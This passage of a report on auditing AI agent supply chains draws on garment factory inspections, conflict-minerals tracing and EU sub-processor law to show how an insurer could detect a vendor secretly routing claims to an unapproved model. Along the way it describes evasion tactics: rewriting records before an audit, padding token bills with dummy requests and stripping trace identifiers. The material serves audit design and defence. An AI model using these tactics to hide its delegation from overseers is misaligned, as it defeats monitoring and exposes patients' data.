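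By the time a Bangladeshi organisation took over the inspections in 2020, factories had fixed more than 90% of the hazards that the engineers found in their first inspections. That is a much better record than most audit programmes have, but it doesn't prove that the contract caused all of the improvement, because the government, other brands and the press were also putting pressure on factories. The Accord also had an easier subject to inspect, since a factory can coach its workers in an afternoon but can't hide an overloaded column or a missing fire door from an engineer, even with notice.

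The engineers could inspect only the factories that brands listed as suppliers, so they could not inspect a subcontractor that no brand knew about. The number of such factories is disputed. In *Beyond the Tip of the Iceberg* (2015), Sarah Labowitz and Dorothée Baumann-Pauly of New York University counted more than 7,000 factories making clothes for export. The Accord and its North American counterpart, the Alliance, covered about 27% of them.

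Mark Anner and Jennifer Bair objected in *The Bulk of the Iceberg* (2016) that counting factories makes the programmes look much smaller than they were. By their count, the two programmes covered roughly 70% of workers. Both figures can be right if factories inside the programmes were about six times as large, on average, as those outside. Anner and Bair's measure is better for judging how many people the Accord protected, but the number of factories matters more to a brand that wants to know how many places its orders could secretly go. Thousands of small workshops are also hard to find.

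### Auditing the insurer's vendors

No one appears to have compared announced and unannounced audits of companies that run AI agents, so the rest of this section is inference from factories, hospitals and drug plants.

Suppose the insurer schedules an audit of translation company B for next Tuesday. B demonstrates its agent on 50 sample claims, and the approved model translates all of them. The demonstration is genuine, but B sends claims to the unlisted model C only when it runs out of capacity, and it will make sure it has enough on Tuesday. To find the overflow, the auditor has to examine real customer jobs from days B didn't choose.

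If B overflows on one working day in five, an auditor who picks a single day at random has a 20% chance of seeing it. Raising that chance to 95% takes 14 randomly chosen days. A factory inspector would have to make 14 separate visits, but B's auditor can request the records for 14 past dates at once. The auditor could also ask for B's busiest days, which would probably reveal C sooner. But the overflow rate on those days would overstate B's usual rate, just as inspections of suspect drug plants overstate problems in the industry.

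This advantage disappears if B can change its records before handing them over. The FDA treats 72 hours as short notice, since a drug plant can't rebuild a production line in three days. But B could have an approved model retranslate the 80 claims and replace the originals in an afternoon. The auditor would need to copy the records as soon as B learns which dates matter or, better, have them sent to someone outside B during the work.

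The kind of record matters as much as the timing. B might offer a dashboard that shows 100% of claims going to approved models, or a written account of how its agent chooses between them. Both resemble the quality system that TÜV Rheinland reviewed. B's bills from model providers, and the time and destination of each request its agent sent, would be the equivalent of PIP's invoices. If the approved provider billed B for 220 translations on a day when B delivered 300, the auditor would know to ask about the other 80.

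B has reasonable objections to this. Raw requests contain patients' medical details, and B's bills may reveal what other customers buy. Copying everything to an auditor would create another place the data could leak from. The insurer could limit the auditor to its own claims and have B remove other customers' names from the bills, but B could hide something in any part it edits.

Auditors may also miss more when they work remotely. *Essays on Audit Program Design, Audit Quality, and Violation Resolution* (Palmarozzo, 2023) found that auditors recorded fewer violations of management standards remotely than in person, possibly because information was harder to get. The gap was smaller for teams with more experience of visiting the site. Agent pipelines have no shop floor, so almost any audit of them will be remote in some sense. An auditor who can search B's systems directly is probably closer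 to the in-person case than one who watches B's staff share a screen.

Finally, the right to audit has to extend to subcontractors. If A's contract gives the insurer's auditor access to B, it should also require B to secure the same access to any company that B uses. European law already works roughly like this for personal data. Under Article 28 of the General Data Protection Regulation, a company that processes data for someone else must allow audits, get permission before bringing in another processor and impose the same data protection obligations on that processor.

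These terms work only if each company passes them on. If B sends claims to C through an ordinary customer account, C's operator has promised the insurer nothing and may refuse to answer its questions. The EU's device auditors have the same difficulty with subcontractors that the manufacturer hasn't named, and the Accord's engineers had it with unlisted workshops. The insurer can use its audit rights against B to look for signs of C, but it can't send an auditor to C without knowing that C exists.

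## Seeing the second tier: questionnaires, choke points and duties to disclose

Companies often do not know who their suppliers' subcontractors are. Villena and Gioia (2018), in *On the riskiness of lower-tier suppliers*, cite a survey of 525 companies in 71 countries in which 73.5% of respondents said they did not know who their tier-two and tier-three suppliers were.

A buyer can try to learn about its suppliers' own suppliers by having each supplier question the next one, or by auditing a choke point, a stage with so few firms that most goods can be checked there. Laws and contracts can also make disclosure a condition of subcontracting. Companies have used questionnaires and choke-point audits on a large scale to trace minerals from central Africa.

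### How the questions travel up the chain

Armed groups in the Democratic Republic of the Congo (DRC) profit from mining tantalum, tin, tungsten and gold, known as conflict minerals. The Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 required the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) to issue a rule that makes companies report on their use of these minerals but doesn't ban them. Companies have filed yearly reports since 2014.

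A company starts with a "reasonable country-of-origin inquiry". If the inquiry gives it reason to believe that its minerals may come from the DRC or a neighbouring country, and may not be scrap, it must investigate their source and chain of custody, which the rule calls due diligence.

A phone maker might buy circuit boards from a firm that buys capacitors from another firm, which buys its tantalum from a smelter. Because the phone maker doesn't buy the tantalum directly, it sends its suppliers a standard form, the Conflict Minerals Reporting Template, to find out which smelters processed the metal. The suppliers have to ask their own suppliers, and each firm passes the answers on to its customer.

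GAO's *Conflict Minerals* (2024) describes problems with surveying suppliers. About 95% of the companies that filed reports in 2023 surveyed their suppliers, and 42% of those said that some suppliers hadn't replied. About 43% of all companies that filed reported incomplete or inaccurate answers. These estimates come from a random sample of 100 of the 1,017 reports and have a margin of error of up to 10 percentage points.

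Some suppliers list every smelter behind everything they make, including products the customer doesn't buy, so a phone maker can't tell which smelters are behind its own phones. Some distributors refuse to answer because they aren't manufacturers. In electronics, a component may also go back and forth between two or three factories several times, which makes its history hard to reconstruct.

### How many companies could name the origin

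*Challenges for Global Supply Chain Sustainability* (Kim and Davis, 2016) examined every conflict minerals report from more than 1,300 companies. Almost 80% of the companies said they couldn't determine the country of origin, and only 1% could certify with near certainty that their products were conflict-free. Companies with larger and more dispersed supply chains did worse. According to a summary of the study by The Journalist's Resource, *Conflict minerals and firms' ignorance over their supply chains*, spending more on due diligence made no statistically detectable difference.

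Companies have since become better at the first inquiry. The share that couldn't tell at that stage whether their minerals might come from the region fell from 67% in 2014 to 33% in 2023. But GAO's estimates for 2023 show that companies became less certain when they looked further:

| Where the minerals came from | After the first inquiry | After due diligence |
|---|---|---|
| Possibly the DRC or a neighbour | 47% | 33% |
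| Somewhere else | 15% | 0% |
| Scrap or recycling only | 1% | 0% |
| Could not determine | 33% | 62% |
| No clear answer | 4% | 5% |

The right-hand column covers only the companies that did due diligence, about 94% of the total. Companies need only a reason to believe something in the first inquiry, so they may hold themselves to a higher standard later. GAO's *Conflict Minerals* report on the 2022 filings put the share that couldn't reach a final answer at 53%. With samples this small, the rise to 62% may be due to chance.

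The rule also gives companies little reason to find out. Under guidance from the SEC's staff, a company needs an independent audit of its report only if it labels a product "DRC conflict free", so a company that says it doesn't know avoids the cost and risk of an audit. None of the 100 companies in GAO's sample used that label, and only seven of all 1,017 companies filed an audit.

Further staff guidance in 2017 led some companies to believe that the SEC wouldn't penalise them for ignoring the rule. The rule remains in force, and Skadden's *Conflict Minerals Disclosures Due June 1, 2026* (2026) reports that the SEC still offers relief from enforcement of some due diligence requirements.

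### Auditing the smelters

There are thousands of mines and manufacturers but only a few hundred smelters and refiners, and newly mined ore has to go through one of these plants to become usable metal. An industry body, the Responsible Minerals Initiative, runs a programme in which independent assessors check how the plants buy their minerals, and it publishes a list of those that meet its standard. About 79% of the companies that filed in 2023 used data from this or a similar programme.

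The phone maker compares the published list with the smelters its suppliers named, so it doesn't have to trace anything beyond the smelter. It still needs the questionnaires to learn which smelters it depends on. If a supplier leaves out an uncertified smelter, the list won't reveal the omission.

Smelters also consider their sources commercially sensitive. GAO reports that some audit programmes tell customers only whether a smelter's sources are high-risk or low-risk, and others publish one combined list of countries for all the smelters they audit. A phone maker can therefore have good reason to believe that its tantalum didn't fund an armed group, even if it doesn't know where the tantalum came from. That is enough for many buyers, and the low share of companies that can name an origin makes the system look somewhat worse than it is.

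Smelters take part voluntarily, and some have withdrawn. They argue that the SEC's rule doesn't cover many of their direct customers. Before ore reaches the smelter, some schemes tag bags of it at approved mines, but smuggling continues and gold is particularly hard to trace.

Zhang (2020), in *Social Responsibility in Supply Networks*, looks at the economics of the choke point. Apple, GE, HP, Intel and Microsoft started a fund to pay for smelters' first audits. Because the list of certified smelters is public, a company could benefit without paying, yet dozens of others contributed. In Zhang's laboratory experiment, a group's contributions rose from roughly 11 points a round to 26 when one player could invite another to commit money first. Choke-point audits may therefore need a few large buyers to go first. Zhang's theoretical model also suggests that if penalties push enough manufacturers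 towards certified metal, its price may rise so far that some give up on it.

GAO found no evidence that the SEC's conflict minerals disclosure rule reduced violence in the eastern DRC, and found that the rule was associated with the spread of violence around informal gold mines. The SEC disputed some of GAO's findings and methods. GAO suggests that armed groups may have fought harder for gold partly because it is easier to carry and harder to trace than the other three minerals the rule covers.

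### When a buyer gains by not looking

Zhang also models a buyer that decides which suppliers to audit. If the buyer finds a violation, it must either pay to fix the problem or drop the supplier, and dropping suppliers reduces competition and raises prices. Under some conditions, the buyer does best to stop auditing and start production with suppliers it hasn't checked.

A simplified version with one supplier shows why. Suppose that the supplier breaks the rules with probability *q*, an audit costs *A* and always finds the violation, and fixing it costs *F*. If the buyer doesn't audit, outsiders expose a violation with probability *e*, which costs the buyer *L*. Not looking costs *qeL* on average, and looking costs *A* + *qF*. The buyer therefore gains by not looking when:

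*eL* < *F* + *A*/*q*

With a 20% chance of a violation, a $5,000 audit and a $100,000 repair, the right-hand side is $125,000. If outsiders would expose only one violation in ten, the buyer will audit only if exposure would cost it more than $1.25 million. Making the audit free would lower that threshold only to $1 million, while raising the chance of exposure to one in two would lower it to $250,000 even with the $5,000 audit.

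This result holds only if the buyer must act on what it finds. If the buyer could ignore bad news at no extra cost, a free audit could never leave it worse off. A duty to publish the findings, or a public promise to do so, can also discourage companies from investigating, because it makes bad findings more damaging to them. Stanford GSB's *The Costs and Benefits of Supply Chain Transparency* quotes the researcher Kalkanci's conclusion that mandatory disclosure isn't effective without an adequate prospect of penalties for the harm itself.

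### Leaving the second tier to the first

Many buyers ask their direct suppliers to manage the rest of the chain. *Managing Social Responsibility in Multitier Supply Chains* models a chain of three firms in which the tier-two supplier may cause harm. The buyer's best choice is always one of three extremes: working with the tier-two supplier itself, leaving this entirely to the tier-one supplier, or not ensuring responsible behaviour at all. Some kinds of outside pressure lead to less responsible behaviour.

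*Effect of Guided Delegation and Information Proximity on Multitier Responsible Sourcing* models an arrangement closer to the insurer's, in which the buyer names an authorized tier-two supplier and may audit whether the tier-one supplier uses it. This arrangement can raise both the buyer's profit and the risk of harm, because the buyer may find audits, which don't catch everything, cheaper than paying the tier-one supplier a premium to buy responsibly. Leaving the auditing to the tier-one supplier often doesn't raise the buyer's profit, and whenever it does, the risk of harm rises too.

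These results are theoretical, but fieldwork also suggests that delegation is unreliable. Villena and Gioia held 165 interviews at three multinationals with a reputation for sustainability, nine of their tier-one suppliers and 22 lower-tier suppliers. The multinationals monitored their direct suppliers, but those suppliers seldom demanded the same of their own suppliers. The lower-tier firms did little about labour and environmental problems because they saw few consequences for ignoring them.

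According to an account of the study in BusinessDay, all five lower-tier suppliers that the researchers visited in Mexico lacked an environmental management system. The ten in China and Taiwan had dangerous working conditions and chronic overtime, and three of the seven in the United States had high concentrations of chemicals in the air. The multinationals contributed to these problems by placing orders that exceeded suppliers' capacity. The study covered only three supply networks, all headed by unusually committed companies, so it can't show how common these problems are. An average buyer probably does no better, though.

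Delegating oversight to suppliers may work better when the buyer rewards them for it. Wilhelm and Villena (2021), in *Cascading Sustainability in Multi-tier Supply Chains*, surveyed 134 Chinese suppliers of a European electronics company. They asked whether each supplier monitored, selected and audited its own suppliers on environmental and social grounds, and scored the answers from 1 to 5. Suppliers that reported one point more in rewards from customers, such as longer contracts or larger orders, scored 0.44 points higher on average. The association with training was smaller, at about 0.07 points per session.

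The average score was 4.07, which seems high given what Villena and Gioia saw on their visits. Suppliers reported both the rewards and their own behaviour in the same survey, and nobody checked their answers with the second tier, so some may have given flattering answers to both.

The study also matched the survey to audit records. Suppliers with many violations reported doing more to check their own suppliers if the electronics company bought a large share of their output. No such effect was detectable among suppliers with critical violations, such as hiring under-age workers. The estimate is imprecise, but Wilhelm and Villena advise buyers to consider dropping these suppliers.

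### A proposal to make each agent answer for the next

Tomašev and colleagues propose delegated monitoring for AI agents. If A delegates to B and B delegates to C, A usually has no contract with C and may be unable to observe it. B therefore checks C's work, signs a report on it and sends it to A with C's own signed statement. A checks B's work and whether B properly checked C's. If C's work causes a loss, A holds B liable, and B can try to recover the money from C.

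Long chains could still leave nobody clearly responsible, so the proposal adds "liability firebreaks". At each one, an agent must either accept full liability for everything further down the chain or stop and ask the human principal for new authority. In the insurer's case, when B reached its daily limit, it would have had to accept liability for C's translations or ask the insurer before sending them.

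Villena and Gioia found that lower-tier suppliers did little because they expected few consequences. Liability could create those consequences, but nobody appears to have tested the proposal in a real chain of vendors, and it depends on several demanding assumptions.

It assumes that B admits to using C. If B presents C's translations as its own, A receives a signed report with nothing obviously missing. Tomašev and colleagues acknowledge that B may not want to reveal its supplier to its client.

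B must also be able to judge C's work. The paper suggests dividing a task until someone can verify each piece, for example with an automated test. This method works better for software than for medical translation, and it can't reveal a privacy breach.

A also has to trust B's checks. The proposed solution is for a trusted third party to certify them, but it is unclear who would choose and pay the certifier. Holding B liable helps only if B can pay. Tomašev and colleagues suggest that an agent's operator deposit money in advance, but a deposit large enough to cover 80 wrongly refused insurance claims might cost more than the translation job is worth.

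They also warn that competition may reward agents that skip expensive checks, and call for compulsory minimum checks in areas such as health data. Without such rules, an honest B that stops to ask permission could lose business to a competitor that doesn't.

### What European law already requires

Article 28 of the General Data Protection Regulation requires a vendor to get the customer's written permission before bringing in another company, known as a sub-processor. The permission can cover one named company or be general. If it is general, the vendor must tell the customer before adding or replacing a sub-processor so that the customer can object. If a sub-processor fails to meet its data protection obligations, the vendor that hired it remains fully liable to the customer.

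The European Data Protection Board, which brings together national regulators, said in its Opinion 22/2024 that the customer should have the name, address and contact person of every processor and sub-processor in the chain readily available at all times. The customer must also check that they offer sufficient guarantees, more thoroughly where the risk is higher. It doesn't have to collect every contract in the chain, but it can ask for copies.

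Financial companies in the EU, including most insurers, have further duties under the Digital Operational Resilience Act. Delegated Regulation 2025/532, which took effect in July 2025, covers subcontracted technology services that support a critical or important function. Before allowing subcontracting, the financial company must confirm that its vendor can identify the subcontractors involved and tell the company about them. The subcontractor must grant the financial company and its regulators the same rights of access and inspection as the vendor does. The vendor can make a material change to its subcontracting only if the company has approved it or let the notice period pass without objecting.

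An earlier draft also had an article on how the financial company should monitor the whole chain of subcontractors. The European Commission removed it because it went beyond the powers the Act granted.

All these rules apply to companies, not to individual programs, so how far they cover a subagent created during a task depends on which company runs it. If A starts twenty subagents on its own systems, no new company handles the data, so A needs no new consent and doesn't have to disclose them. If B's agent sends claims to C, C's operator becomes a sub-processor, even if the job takes only a few seconds. B needs authorization beforehand, and the insurer should already have the operator's name.

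The notice requirement is hard to meet when agents choose their own suppliers. An agent can find and hire a translation service in seconds, while a customer needs days or weeks to decide whether to object. To comply, B would have to restrict its agent to a list of companies that the insurer had already been able to review.

The law has gaps as well. Article 28 applies only if the text contains personal data, though it may still do so after a patient's name is removed. The financial rules cover services provided "on an ongoing basis", so a single afternoon's overflow might fall outside them, although a standing arrangement to send overflow to C probably wouldn't. Neither set of rules will reveal C if B breaks the law and says nothing, but they make it easier for the insurer to demand names and to hold B liable if C is discovered.

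### Where agents' work might pass through a choke point

An agent pipeline also depends on companies that serve many vendors at once. No one appears to audit delegation between agents the way smelters are audited, so the following is an inference from what these companies normally handle.

| Service | What it can see | What it can't see |
|---|---|---|
| Model provider | Which account sent a request, when and how much text it contained, and often the text itself | Whom the account holder is working for, whether that customer consented, and work sent to other models |
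| Cloud host | Who rents which machines, how heavily they use them and how much data they send | Usually the content of the work, and so whether a machine is translating claims or doing something else |
| Payment service | Who paid whom, when and how much | Which job a payment covers, and work that is free or prepaid |
| Identity service | Which company or agent proved its identity to which other service | What it did afterwards, and agents that share a login or use services that don't check |

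Model providers are the closest equivalent to smelters, because few companies sell access to the most capable models and every request passes through their systems. With B's permission, the approved provider could give the insurer its own count of B's translation jobs, which would be more reliable than bills that B hands over.

However, a provider can't confirm that B sent nothing elsewhere. A translation doesn't have to pass through a large model provider the way newly mined tin has to pass through a smelter. C's operator could download an open-weight model, which anyone can run, and use it on its own machines, where no model provider or cloud host would see the work. A payment service's records might still show that B pays C's operator every month. That would give the insurer a name to ask about, but it wouldn't show that the payments were related to the insurer's claims.

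Privacy is harder to protect here than in an audit of B alone, because a model provider's records cover thousands of unrelated customers, some of whom pay for services that keep no copy of their text. The insurer would probably do better to ask for totals and timestamps for B's account than for the requests themselves.

EU financial supervisors can already directly inspect technology companies that they designate as critical to the financial sector. These inspections are the closest thing to a choke-point audit in the insurer's industry, but they are meant to keep services secure and running. To trace delegation, supervisors would have to ask the companies different questions. Vendors with something to hide might then move work to models on private machines, much as armed groups may have turned to gold because it was harder to trace.

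## What a provenance log must record, and how to find what it leaves out

The insurer can learn from a model provider's records how much work vendor B sent to the approved model, but not which claims B sent elsewhere. To find that out, it needs a provenance log, which records who did what, on whose instruction and with which inputs.

### What each entry has to contain

To rebuild a delegation chain, an auditor needs an entry for every handoff with these fields:

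| Field | Why an auditor needs it |
|---|---|
| Caller and callee | To identify both agents and the companies that run them |
| Parent task | To link the handoff to the one that led to it |
| Instruction | To see whether the caller passed on the principal's conditions |
| Scope of authority | To see what the callee could read, do and delegate, and until when |
| Model and version | To check the model against the approved list, or to run it again |
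| Inputs | To see which data the callee received |
| Output | To trace a mistake in the final product back to its source |
| Time | To put handoffs in order and compare them with other records |

The parent task field is easy to overlook. B's agents may be working for several customers at once, and without this field the auditor can't tell which calls belong to the insurer's job. The model field should name both the model the caller requested and the model that answered, because a service can switch models.

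Companies may be tempted to leave agents' inputs out of the log because they are bulky and often confidential. In *Seeing the Whole Elephant*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026) examined 184 failures by teams of agents for which other researchers had kept the agents' outputs but not their inputs. They judged that in at least 21% of these cases a developer couldn't reliably tell what had gone wrong. For their own tests, they placed a small program between the agents and their models to copy every request and response, which required no change to the agents. A vendor could do the same, but the program would capture only the calls that pass through it.

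### The insurer's log with and without model C

Suppose that everyone in the insurer's chain keeps an honest log. Joined together, the entries might look like this:

| Field | Insurer to A | A to B | B to C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Caller | Insurer's claims department | A's orchestrator | B's agent |
| Callee | A's orchestrator | B's agent | Model C, run by a fourth company |
| Parent task | None | Insurer to A | A to B |
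| Instruction | Summarise 1,000 claims in English | Translate 300 claims into English | Translate 80 claims into English |
| Scope of authority | Only A and B may read the claims | B may read these 300 claims | C may read these 80 claims |
| Callee's model | A's model, version 3.1 | B's model, version 2.0 | C, version 1.4 |
| Inputs | Claims 1–1,000 | Claims 701–1,000 | Claims 921–1,000 |
| Output | 1,000 summaries | 300 translations, 80 of them from C | 80 translations |
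| Time | 09:00–17:30 | 09:10–16:40 | 14:20–15:05 |

The auditor has to compare columns to find the breach. The insurer allowed only A and B to read the claims, but C read 80 of them. The insurer's condition appears only in the first column, because A left it out when writing to B.

Here is the same log if B does not record its handoff to C:

| Field | Insurer to A | A to B |
|---|---|---|
| Caller | Insurer's claims department | A's orchestrator |
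| Callee | A's orchestrator | B's agent |
| Parent task | None | Insurer to A |
| Instruction | Summarise 1,000 claims in English | Translate 300 claims into English |
| Scope of authority | Only A and B may read the claims | B may read these 300 claims |
| Callee's model | A's model, version 3.1 | B's model, version 2.0 |
| Inputs | Claims 1–1,000 | Claims 701–1,000 |
| Output | 1,000 summaries | 300 translations |
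| Time | 09:00–17:30 | 09:10–16:40 |

In this version, B received 300 claims and returned 300 translations, and both companies are on the insurer's list. An auditor who had only this log would conclude that no claim had left the approved companies.

### What happened and who allowed it

Software developers already record much of this information in traces, which follow a request through the programs that handle it. They use traces mainly to find slow or broken parts. OpenTelemetry, an open-source framework for collecting traces, has conventions for recording details about AI agents, such as the agent's name, the model and the number of tokens used.

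*PROV-AGENT* (2025), from a team at Oak Ridge National Laboratory, extends PROV, an older general standard for recording how data was produced. It adds agents' prompts, responses and decisions and links them to the rest of a scientific workflow, so a researcher can trace an error from one agent's output into another's input. The team tested it on a workflow that ran across several computing facilities. However, B may not want a complete record, whereas people running an experiment together usually do.

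A trace could show that B's agent called C at 14:20 without showing whether the insurer had agreed. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues, 2026), a review of 89 sources, explains this by separating two maps of the same job. One records who holds authority and who gave it to them. The other records where information came from and where it went. Ordinary traces are much closer to the second, and an auditor needs both to call a handoff unauthorized.

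C's operator accepted B's request because B had a valid account, but an account that gives B permission to use C doesn't show that B had permission to send it the insurer's claims. The log also needs a dated history of what the insurer permitted, because permissions change. If the insurer adds C to its list on Wednesday, Monday's transfer was still unauthorized.

*AI Identity* (Otsuka, Toyoda and Leung, 2026) cites figures showing that only 21.9% of organisations treat agents as having identities of their own, and that 45.6% run them on shared API keys, the passwords that programs use to log in to a service. If all of B's agents share a key, C's operator can see that B sent a request but not which agent sent it. Otsuka and colleagues also found no standard in use for checking a chain of more than one delegation.

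### A proposal to the Internet Engineering Task Force

*An Architecture for Auditing AI Agent Delegation and Interactions* (Kühlewind and Birkholz, 2026) proposes a shared way of recording delegation across companies. Mirja Kühlewind of the telecoms company Ericsson and Henk Birkholz of the German research institute Fraunhofer SIT submitted it in May 2026 to the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which develops many of the internet's technical standards. They published a revised version in September as *An Architecture for Auditing Agent Delegation and Interactions*.

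The revised version gives the example of a traveller who asks an agent for a cheap flight. The agent contacts a booking agency's agent, which contacts an airline's agent, and the traveller ends up with a business-class ticket that can't be cancelled. To get a refund, the traveller has to know which of the three agents went wrong.

In the proposed design, each party records its own part of the job. The user's system records prompts and approvals, the agent records its actions and delegations, and any outside service records the requests it receives. An identifier travels with every request, so an auditor can later join up records from different companies. There are four types of record:

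| Record | What it covers | Example from the insurer's job |
|---|---|---|
| Interaction | Prompts, instructions, approvals and refusals | The insurer orders 1,000 summaries |
| Action | A call to a tool or service, recorded where it takes effect | B's agent calls its translation model |
| Delegation | Who gave authority to whom, for what and until when | A lets B read 300 claims |
| Authorization transition | A change in permission, and who or what caused it | The insurer adds a company to its list |

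The last type supplies the dated history missing from traces. An auditor who reads these records in sequence can work out what an agent was allowed to do at any moment. The sample delegation record names both agents, the permission and its expiry time, but it lacks fields the insurer would want for the model and its version. Kühlewind and Birkholz describe their field names as placeholders, so this could easily change.

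Records kept by outside services are the most useful for finding hidden delegation because they show each request as the service received it, not as the agent reported it. If C's operator took part, it would have its own record of the 80 claims even if B recorded nothing. But if B removed the identifier before sending the claims, nothing in C's records would link them to the insurer. Kühlewind and Birkholz acknowledge that their design doesn't address services that refuse to keep records or operators who all collude.

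They also want an independent service to collect and sign the records, because outsiders have little reason to trust an agent's records of itself. The September version adds a simpler option, in which each agent's operator keeps its own store and exchanges records with the agents it deals with. Kühlewind and Birkholz note that this requires more trust in the operator. In both options, the records are meant to show afterwards what happened, and the proposal doesn't cover blocking a handoff in progress.

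The proposal is an individual submission that the IETF has not endorsed, and it expires on 11 March 2027 unless someone updates or replaces it. *Agent Use of Delegation and Interaction Traceability (AUDIT)* (Kühlewind, 2026) requested an IETF session to set up a working group on the subject. *New draft on AI Agent Auditing and proposed BoF/WG charter* (Birkholz, 2026) shared the draft charter with a related group for comment. Under that charter, the working group would have written technical standards and left auditing policy to others.

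The IETF declined Kühlewind's request on 6 July 2026, and the request's public history gives no reason. Overlap with other work may have been one. In May, the engineer Thomas Fossati had warned on a mailing list that the plan overlapped with at least four existing groups. One of them maintains OAuth, a standard for granting programs access to accounts. In June, that group counted seven separate drafts on delegation and wondered whether it was "way too early" to combine them, according to minutes published by the IETF (2026). The IETF is less likely to have objected to agents as a subject, since three of the five sessions of this kind that it listed for its July meeting were about them.

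### Why a log cannot prove that it is complete

If B had translated all 300 claims with its own approved model, its honest log would have been identical to the second version above, which leaves out C. The insurer therefore can't tell an honest B from a dishonest one by studying the log more closely.

More detail doesn't help, because B can add convincing detail to a false entry. Tamper-evident storage can show that nobody changed or removed an entry after B wrote it, but not that B wrote an entry for every handoff. An honest company can also leave gaps when its agents hand off work outside the channels it records.

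To find a missing entry, the insurer needs a record that B doesn't control.

### Checking a log against what the work consumed

A supplier's work uses resources, and someone else often records them. Reconciliation means comparing the work the supplier declares with that independent record.

The simplest version compares a factory's deliveries with its capacity. One apparel factory delivered more than three times its stated monthly capacity, a sign that other factories may have done some of the work. But there could be an innocent explanation, such as an outdated capacity figure, an added night shift, unusually simple garments, stock from earlier months or a subcontractor that the buyer had approved. The mismatch gives a buyer good reason to ask, and the answers are easy to check against payrolls and delivery notes.

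The insurer can run the same check on B. If B has said that it can translate 220 claims a day, it should have to explain how it translated 300 in one day. This check takes almost no effort, but it won't catch a vendor that has spare capacity and sends work elsewhere to save money.

A more sensitive check compares B's transcripts with the model provider's usage records. Providers count text in tokens, short pieces of text that average about three quarters of an English word. If B's transcripts for one month contain 40 million tokens of model-written text and its approved provider billed it for 25 million, the other 15 million came from elsewhere.

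Before accusing B, the auditor has to rule out several ordinary causes:

- The transcripts may include text that no model wrote, such as the original claims or search results.
- The same answer may appear twice, in a subagent's transcript and again in its parent's.
- The auditor may have counted tokens differently. Models divide text in different ways, and the differences can be large in languages other than English.
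- The bill may cover different dates, or B may have a second account with the same provider.
- B may have reused stored translations of standard phrases, or run an approved model on its own machines.

Other differences between the bill and the transcripts can hide a real gap. An agent usually resends the whole conversation to the model at every step, so the tokens sent can total many times the length of the transcript. The auditor should therefore compare only the text that the model wrote. Even that count may include reasoning that the provider bills for but B's transcripts leave out. If 5 million of the 25 million billed tokens were hidden reasoning, the bill would account for only 20 million of the tokens in the transcripts, and the unexplained amount would rise from 15 million to 20 million.

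Comparing totals reveals large transfers but can miss small ones. If the two counts normally agree to within 5%, the comparison will reveal a day when B sends out 80 of 300 claims (27%), but not one when it sends out ten (3%). B could also hide transfers by presenting tokens it used for other customers as work for the insurer. The insurer can prevent this by requiring B to use a separate account for the insurer's claims.

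B could also send meaningless requests to the approved provider until the totals match. At a hypothetical price of $10 per million tokens, hiding 15 million tokens would cost only $150. A check that matches individual requests is much harder to defeat. For each translation, the auditor looks for a request of about the right size at about the right time. To pass, B would have to send the 80 claims to the approved model, which removes most of its reason for using C.

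No one appears to have tested how often reconciliation would catch hidden delegation between agents. Reconciliation also depends on the provider keeping records for long enough and B letting the insurer see them. Even if a gap remains after every check, the insurer can conclude only that some of the work came from a source missing from the log, and can't identify that source as C.

### Finding the agent responsible for a failure

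If a claimant complains about a wrong summary, an auditor with a complete log may still have to search a long record for the agent that made the mistake. Several experiments have measured how well language models can identify the responsible agent from a log.

Zhang, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?*, built the Who&When test from 184 failures by 127 multi-agent systems. Three experts marked the agent responsible for each failure and the decisive step, meaning the earliest step where a correction would have turned the failure into a success. The researchers then asked language models to find the same agent and step. The models either read the whole log at once, went through it one step at a time until they found a mistake, or repeatedly chose the half of the remaining log that seemed to contain the mistake.

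Who&When contains mostly what the agents wrote. Chen and colleagues built a newer test from 220 failures with complete records, including every input and each system's setup. Among the methods that used only these records, an AI investigator that could search them worked best. The researchers also let the investigator rerun the system from a suspect step to see whether a change would have prevented the failure.

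| Test and evidence available | Right agent | Right step |
|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues, mostly agents' outputs | 53.5% | 14.2% |
| Chen and colleagues, outputs only | 54% | 17% |
| Chen and colleagues, complete records | 65.9% | 30.3% |
| Chen and colleagues, complete records and reruns | 66.7% | 33.3% |

Chen and colleagues removed information from the same records, so the difference in accuracy between outputs alone and complete records is good evidence that inputs and set-up details matter. Removing only the inputs lowered step-level accuracy to 19%. The investigator also knew the correct answer to the task the agents had failed, which an insurer with a disputed summary may not know. Without that answer, accuracy with complete records fell to 59.1% at the agent level and 26.1% at the step level.

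Naming the agent at fault is easier than finding the step where it went wrong, because a log usually contains a handful of agents and many more steps. A model can also name the right agent for the wrong reason. *Can Failed Trajectories Reveal Where Agents Go Wrong?* (2026) reports that GPT-4o named the right agent in 59.8% of cases but the right step in only 6.9% on the part of Who&When that comes from a hand-built system. Those logs average 5.7 agents, so a random guess would name the right one about one time in six.

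Models trained for this job do better. *ASCon* (2026) describes one that found the right agent 81.6% of the time and the right step 63.9% of the time. These are the best figures here, but they come from a different set of failures in code, mathematics and agent tasks, so they aren't directly comparable with the table. On the hand-built part of Who&When, *StepFinder* (2026) reports finding the right step more than three times as often as a language model that reads one step at a time.

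*A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems* (2026) still describes language models' performance at failure attribution as poor, and examines whether they lack the ability or fail to express what they have worked out. Current models may do better than these figures suggest, since the strongest models Chen and colleagues tested included GPT-4o, DeepSeek-R1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, all released in 2025 or earlier.

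People find the task hard too. Zhang and colleagues' experts were unsure about 15% to 30% of their own answers. Before Chen and colleagues' experts discussed the cases, their agreement was 0.72 on the agent and 0.64 on the step, measured by Krippendorff's alpha, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce. Neither study gives an accuracy figure for people, because both used the experts' final agreed answers as the answer key.

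Part of the difficulty is defining responsibility. Suppose B's agent drops a "not" from a medical report, and A's agent, whose job includes checking translations, misses it. Under Zhang and colleagues' definition, the decisive mistake is B's, since correcting it would have prevented the failure. Chen and colleagues would blame A, because the failure was still preventable until A missed the error. An insurer should agree on one of these rules with its vendors before anything goes wrong.

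These tests also differ from an audit for hidden delegation because the agent at fault always appears in their logs. If C mistranslates a report and B has left C out of the log, even a perfect investigator can only name B. Blaming B may be fair, since B is responsible for the work it passed on, but C would go undiscovered.

### What logging costs

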